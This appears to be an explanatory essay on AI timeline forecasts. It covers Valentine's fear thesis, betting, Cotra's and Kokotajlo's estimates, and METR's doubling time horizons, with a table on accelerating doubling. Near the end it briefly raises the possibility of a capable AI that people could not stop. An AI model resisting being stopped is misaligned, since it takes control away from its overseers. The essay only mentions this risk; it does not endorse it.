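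Valentine wanted predictions that people could check sooner, because waiting ten years could mean a lot of pointless suffering. Betting is one way to do that. When somebody online gave a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs would exist by 2027, a skeptic offered to pay $3,000 if it existed by then and collect $1,000 if it did not. At those odds, someone who believes the 25% estimate should expect to break even.

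Valentine's own theory is also hard to check, and the post acknowledges that if fear is not driving the community, that might be hard to prove. One commenter suggested looking at how much people talk about timelines. Dates matter for strategy, but they matter even more to someone gripped by a story about doom. If people discuss dates more than their strategic value warrants, as Ben Pace thought they did in 2018, that is some evidence for Valentine's theory. But *Enough about AI timelines* offers a less dramatic explanation, that people enjoy having the right answer and forecasting feels like a game. Another of Valentine's readers pointed out that even proof that the forecasts were distorted would give no particular reason to blame trauma.

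Fear helps a warning spread whether or not it is true. After the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety in 2026, talk of human extinction spread much further than usual. *One resignation turned the embers* attributes this partly to the fact that "fear sells".

### Are the estimates mostly noise?

Forecasters' estimates have differed by decades, and some forecasters have changed theirs substantially. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) describes a detailed model, finished in 2020, that gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by around 2050. Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Even then, Cotra's own probabilities "bounced around quite a lot". A critic later noted that a reasonable variant of the model could have produced earlier dates. Someone who replied to the critic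 had once suspected forecasters of choosing early dates because they wanted to live to see such AI, but now agreed with the critic that forecasters were biased toward later dates.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, told Valentine in 2025 that he had honestly believed in its short timeline. By then his median estimate was the end of 2028, about a year later than his estimate the year before. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

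Part of the disagreement is about what the date refers to. AI could automate AI research some time before it transforms the world. *Enough about AI timelines* asks what the forecasts are counting down to, since its author thinks AI has basically reached human level already.

Progress itself is easier to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates their time horizons. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. If that rate continued, they would reach about 2,000 hours, a working year, around the second half of 2028.

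Extending the trend takes an assumption about whether it will keep its pace. Some forecasters expect it to speed up, because people seem to find it easier to go from one-year tasks to two-year tasks than from one-month tasks to two-month tasks. If every doubling takes less time than the last by a fixed percentage, the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. The table starts from METR's 3.6 months (the 10% is only an illustration):

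| How much longer the tasks must get | Every doubling takes 3.6 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| about 1,000 times (10 doublings) | 36 months | 23 months |
| about a billion times (30 doublings) | 108 months | 34 months |

Making the target a million times harder to reach delays it by six years with steady doubling, but by only 11 months with accelerating doubling, where no target takes longer than 36 months. Someone who examined one forecasting model of this kind complained that changing its baseline parameter by a factor of a million hardly moved the predicted date. The prediction depended mostly on the assumption that progress would accelerate, and much less on where AI stood at the time.

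Yuan's verdict therefore holds up better for exact dates than for progress in general. A year that someone picks because it feels right may well be noise, and a detailed model can have a guess hidden among its assumptions. But the growth METR measured is far too large and regular to be noise, and anyone who took Yuan's comment as a reason to expect little from AI for decades would have been badly wrong.

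None of these figures measures the chance of catastrophe. A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, but not what the model would do with that ability or whether people could stop it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction above 10%. Someone could accept METR's trend and still think that figure is much too high or much too low.

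The 20 years that once worried Yuan are not over either. Even counted from 2013, when Yuan first spent time with the rationalists, they last until 2033, within the period Habryka described. Very powerful AI could easily arrive by then without wiping anyone out.
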